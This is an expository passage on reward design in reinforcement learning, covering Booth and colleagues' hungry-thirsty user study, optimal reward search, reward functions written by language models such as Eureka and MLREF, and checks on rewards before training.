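Booth and colleagues tested whether a reward can work for one learner and fail for another. They used a task that Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto introduced in 2009. An agent spends 200 steps in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. At each step it can move, eat or drink. It counts as fed only if it ate on the last step, and it can't eat while thirsty. It has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step and must return to the water to drink. The designer's score is the number of steps on which the agent is fed.

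The reward depends only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty, so four numbers define it. The table shows the designer's score used as a reward, the best reward Singh and colleagues found for a version of the task without a time limit, and a reward written by participant P23 in Booth and colleagues' user study.

| State | Designer's score | Singh and colleagues | P23 |
|---|---|---|---|
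| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 | 0.5 |
| Fed, thirsty | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Singh and colleagues' reward penalizes a hungry agent less if it isn't thirsty, so the agent has a reason to drink before it has ever eaten.

Booth and colleagues tried 5,196 rewards, each made up of four values between −1 and 1. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each reward and ranked the rewards by how often the agents were fed during training. Then they changed one setting and ranked the rewards again. They also compared four algorithms on 107 rewards that participants in the user study wrote. The table gives the rank correlation between each pair of rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. A2C and DDQN, like PPO, are standard algorithms that use neural networks.

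| What changed | Rewards ranked | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 or 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, PPO or A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Algorithm, PPO or Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| Algorithm, the other four pairs | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 |

If we ignore ties, a correlation of 0.07 means that a random pair of rewards has the same order in both settings 53.5% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

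Some of this disagreement may be noise, because ten agents per reward give only a rough average and chance can reorder rewards that perform about equally. Booth and colleagues therefore repeated the most extreme cases. One reward gives 0.1 when the agent is fed and not thirsty, and −1 otherwise. Over 1,000 training runs with each discount factor, agents were fed on about 47 of the 200 steps with a factor of 0.8, but on only about 6 with 0.99. One possible reason is that the discounted total for staying hungry forever is −5 with the lower factor and −100 with the higher one. If the agent's estimates start at 0, they take far longer to fall to −100, and until they do, the agent keeps overestimating actions it hasn't tried.

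Another difference shrank when the experiment was repeated, but it was still large. With one reward, agents using DDQN were fed on about 232,000 steps in total over 5,000 attempts, and agents using A2C on only 107. In 30 new runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. One would expect some shrinkage after picking out the most extreme case. The best reward also differed between nearly all pairs of settings or algorithms. The exception was PPO and A2C, for which the designer's score itself worked best.

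### What experts wrote

In a user study, Booth and colleagues gave 30 experts an hour to train the best agent they could for this task, choosing the reward, the algorithm and its settings. An expert was anyone who had done research with reinforcement learning or passed a thorough course on it. Most participants were PhD students, and seven were advanced undergraduates. Every available algorithm could learn from the designer's score alone, but 97% of the participants added hints. They tried about four rewards on average.

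83% of the final rewards made the right policy the best one when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners.

P23's reward is one that works in the first case and fails in the second, and simple arithmetic shows why. In the smaller grid, food and water are at most nine steps apart. Suppose the agent walks nine steps to the food without getting thirsty. It then eats ten times on average before thirst strikes, walks nine steps back and drinks, which makes 29 steps in all. Under P23's reward this round trip earns

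$$\underbrace{10 \times 0.5}_{\text{walking out, one drink}} + \underbrace{9 \times 1 + 0.5}_{\text{ten meals}} - \underbrace{9 \times 0.05}_{\text{walking back}} = 14.05$$

Staying at the water for 29 steps earns 14.5, so the best policy is to drink forever and never eat. If the food is only three steps away, the round trip takes 17 steps and earns 11.35, compared with 8.5 for drinking over the same period. The trip is still worthwhile even though the agent will sometimes get thirsty on the way and have to turn back.

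Booth and colleagues asked participants to think aloud, and 83% chose rewards by judging how good each state was. A typical participant gave the best state 1 and the worst −1, then put the other two in between. These numbers are reasonable as ratings of individual states, but the agent adds them up. A mediocre state where the agent can stay indefinitely may therefore be worth more than a good one that takes a long time to reach. Only 30% of the participants mentioned how rewards accumulate. One of them, P23, remarked that rewarding an agent for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go".

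The study also found that 15 of the 22 participants who could be assessed (68%) had overfitted their rewards. Booth and colleagues tested every reward each participant had tried, replacing the participant's algorithm with three standard algorithms. They counted the final reward as overfitted if an earlier one did clearly better with any of the three. One participant tried a reward that led to about 138,000 fed steps with DDQN, then submitted another that led to about 1,000.

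That test is rather easy to fail, because "clearly better" meant only 20,000 more fed steps over 5,000 attempts, or four per attempt, and each participant's final reward had to pass several comparisons. The result for opposite corners is more reliable, because Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy under each reward instead of relying on a training run. More than half of the participants wrote a reward that could fail at its own task, even though the world had only four relevant states.

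### Searching with the designer's score

A computer can also run the loop. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, call this the optimal reward problem. Let $R_O$ be the objective reward, which expresses what the designer wants, and let $\theta$ be a list of numbers that defines the reward $R(\cdot\,;\theta)$ that the agent receives. The best choice is

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \lim_{N\to\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=0}^{N} R_O(s_t) \;\middle|\; R(\cdot\,;\theta)\right]$$

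The agent pursues $R(\cdot\,;\theta)$, and an outer search scores the resulting behaviour by $R_O$. $R_O$ itself is the best reward for an agent that can find and follow the best policy, but an agent with limited abilities may do better with a different reward.

In one experiment, a simulated bird looks for worms in a grid of three rows and three columns. Walls between the rows turn each row into a corridor with a dead end on the right. Only one worm is present at a time, at the dead end of a corridor. When the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The objective reward is 1 for each worm eaten. The bird chooses every action by planning a fixed number of steps ahead.

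After a meal, the bird needs five or six moves to leave its corridor and reach the end of another, and one more action to eat. A bird that plans six steps beyond its next action looks just far enough ahead to foresee the most distant meal. If it plans only four steps beyond, it considers five actions, none of which can earn anything under the objective reward, so all its options look equally good and it wanders. Adding a small reward for entering cells it hasn't visited recently gives it a reason to leave the empty corridor.

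Sorg and colleagues compared birds that kept the objective reward with birds whose reward changed as they acted. Their algorithm estimates how a small change in each reward value would affect the bird's plans, and therefore how many worms it eats, then adjusts the values in the direction that should increase that count. Birds that planned six steps ahead did equally well with and without these adjustments, while birds that planned four steps ahead ate more worms with them.

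Unlike potential-based shaping, this approach is not meant to preserve the best policy. The best reward for a limited agent often leads it to behave differently from an unlimited agent under the objective reward. That reward may also stop being the best if the agent improves, which fits Booth and colleagues' finding that good rewards depend on the learner.

The designer still has to define the outer score $R_O$, and any fault in it carries over to the result. For example, an outer score that counts only escapes would give the highest score to a bonus that makes the agent pick up the key repeatedly before it escapes. If escapes are rare, every candidate reward may lead to zero escapes, which leaves the search no basis for choosing between them.

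Scoring candidates by training also takes a lot of computing. Booth and colleagues needed between three and eleven minutes to train one neural-network agent. Training ten agents on each of the 5,196 rewards would have taken at least 108 days per algorithm on one machine, so they tested only 107 rewards that way.

### Reward code written by language models

A language model can propose more sensible candidates than a blind search because it can read a description of the task. The best-known early system was Eureka, which Ma and colleagues published in 2024. In its original configuration, a language model writes 16 reward functions from the task description and the simulator's code. The system trains an agent on each, and the model then writes 16 variations on the best one, for five rounds in all. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Eureka as the first system to automate this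 whole loop.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* describes a method that uses fewer resources and tests it on several grid tasks, including an 8-by-8 version of *Door Key*. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, writes one reward function, and an agent trains on it for 500 attempts. A program then checks the results. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20% of the time, the program warns of possible reward hacking. If both figures are below 0.1, it warns that the reward may be too weak. The language model uses the warning, the results and its earlier code to write a new version. After up to three rounds, a new agent trains on the final reward for 3,000 attempts.

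The table gives the success rate at the end of training, averaged over ten runs. In KeyCorridor, a related task, the agent has to find its way along a corridor with a locked room.

| Reward | *Door Key*, 8 by 8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward only | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| Language model, one try | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Language model, revised | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Written by a person | 100% | 29.2% |

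The average was 58.3%, but some of the rewards written in one try worked very well and others hardly at all. The researchers trained agents on five of these rewards, using five random seeds for each, and estimated that the choice of reward accounted for 96% of the variation in success.

A common fault, called reward flooding, was that small rewards at every step swamped the reward for finishing. One function gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded in only about 5% of attempts. Such a bonus, like a constant added to every step, can make continuing more rewarding than finishing. Other functions contained errors about the simulator, such as mixing up the numbers that stand for different actions.

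### How much did the feedback help?

Extra training doesn't explain why the revised rewards did better. Trial runs brought their total to as many as 4,500 attempts, but when the researchers allowed 4,500 attempts in the other conditions too, success in *Door Key* was 4.7% with the original reward and 57.9% with rewards written in one try.

Some of the improvement from revision also comes from the prompts. When revising, the language model received a general list of common mistakes that it had not seen on its first try. With neither the list nor the specific warnings, revision reached only 68.6%. With the list alone, it reached 87.6%, and most of the remaining gap comes from one run that ended at 1%, since the other nine averaged about 97%.

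In a stricter comparison, the researchers gave the language model the list and a full description of the simulator from the start. They used three models and ten pairs of runs for each task. Both runs in a pair began with the same reward function, but the model revised it in only one.

| Model | Task | First version | Revised | 95% interval for the difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | *Door Key* | 79.2% | 94.6% | −5.5 to 43.8 |
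| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% | −40.3 to 30.5 |
| Opus 5 | *Door Key* | 91.1% | 99.9% | −0.3 to 26.7 |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% | 3.7 to 29.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | *Door Key* | 99.5% | 99.6% | −0.8 to 1.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% | −25.1 to 51.9 |

Making six comparisons raises the chance that at least one difference will look significant by luck, so the researchers corrected for this. After the correction, none of the six differences was statistically significant.

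Revision may still help, since five of the six averages rose and ten pairs are few when results vary so much. For Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, revision helped in four pairs and made no difference in the other six. With only four differing pairs, the researchers' test can't give a p-value below 0.125, so it could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05 even without the correction. Even so, the comparison suggests that much of the original gain came from telling the model more at the start. Writing three rewards independently and keeping the best one also did well, with 92.3% success in *Door Key*.

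The warnings could also do harm. Simulated running and hopping have no moment of success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero and warned of reward hacking every time. The language model responded by removing useful parts of its reward. Replacing the success-rate test with one based on the trend in the return stopped the false alarms, but the hopping agents still did worse than agents that trained for longer on the original reward.

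Liu and colleagues try to stop good ideas from getting lost between revisions. Eureka rewrites the whole function each time, while their system, MLREF, keeps a pool of separate terms and builds each reward as a weighted sum:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, m_k(s,a)$$

Each $m_k$ is a piece of code that measures one aspect of the behaviour, such as speed or balance, and $w_k$ is its weight. If all the new versions perform much worse than the best so far, the system goes back to the previous pool. On 17 simulated tasks, Liu and colleagues report that MLREF did 25.2% better than strong competing methods at locomotion and 6.6% better at manipulation, and that it improved more steadily from round to round.

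The weights depend partly on the language model's judgement and partly on how closely each term correlates with performance during training. The second criterion can favour habits that merely accompany success, such as keeping to the centre of the lane. MLREF, like Eureka, requires someone to write a score for each task beforehand.

### Checks before training

A designer can find some faults in a reward without training anything. Knox and colleagues propose eight checks, including the comparison between a crashed and a parked car. Several others require only a careful reading to see whether the reward favors a method instead of an outcome, omits an outcome that matters, or counts one twice, and whether its description includes the discount factor and the conditions that end an attempt. A reward that ranks two outcomes in the wrong order is faulty, while a missing or repeated term is only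 a warning.

Knox says there are no established best practices yet, but he sketches a procedure. The designer picks the smallest set of outcomes that distinguishes success from failure, measures each one so that the measurements can be summed over the steps, and combines them in a weighted sum. The designer then adjusts the weights until the reward ranks outcomes, including uncertain ones, as the designer would.

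In *Door Key*, the outcomes might be the time taken and whether the door is shut at the end. The reward is then −1 per step, with a penalty for leaving the door open. Shutting the door takes five extra actions, so the agent will do it only if the penalty is above 5. To set the penalty, the designer can ask how many extra steps a shut door is worth. That question is much easier to answer than how bad an open door is on a scale from −1 to 1.

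Designers need to check the discount factor separately. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward loses 90% of its value after 229 steps. This hardly matters in a small grid, but a car that makes ten decisions a second takes 229 steps in 23 seconds, and an arrival one minute away keeps only about 0.2% of its value. Knox recommends leaving discounting out of the definition of any task that ends, even if the learning algorithm uses it internally.

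Muslimani and colleagues' Trajectory Alignment Coefficient scores how closely a reward's ranking of trajectories matches a person's, and it would have revealed the flaw in P23's reward. To illustrate, we can compare three ways to spend 29 steps when food and water are nine steps apart.

| Behaviour | Fed steps | Return under P23's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Round trip to the food | 10 | 14.05 |
| Drinking throughout | 0 | 14.5 |
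| Standing still, hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1.45 |

The designer's score ranks the round trip first, with drinking and standing still tied for last. P23's reward also ranks the round trip above standing still, but it ranks drinking above the round trip. With one agreement and one conflict, the coefficient is 0. A reward equal to the designer's score would have a coefficient of 1.

The answer depends on which behaviours the designer compares. With the food three steps away, P23's reward ranks the round trip first, and the same three behaviours give a coefficient of 0.82. The coefficient is below 1 only because the reward gives different scores to two failures that the designer considers equal. A designer who checked only that layout would probably approve the reward, so it makes sense to include the hardest layouts and the laziest behaviours in the comparison.

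These checks compare rankings and do not measure how quickly an agent can learn from the reward. Devidze calls this informativeness and treats it as a separate property from leaving the best policy unchanged and being easy to interpret. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two versions of the reward, one that defines the task and one with added hints to help a particular algorithm learn it, so that the designer can adjust the second without changing the first. Knox suggests plotting the returns from both during training. If the return with the hints keeps rising while the return for the task falls, the agent is collecting the hints at the task's expense.
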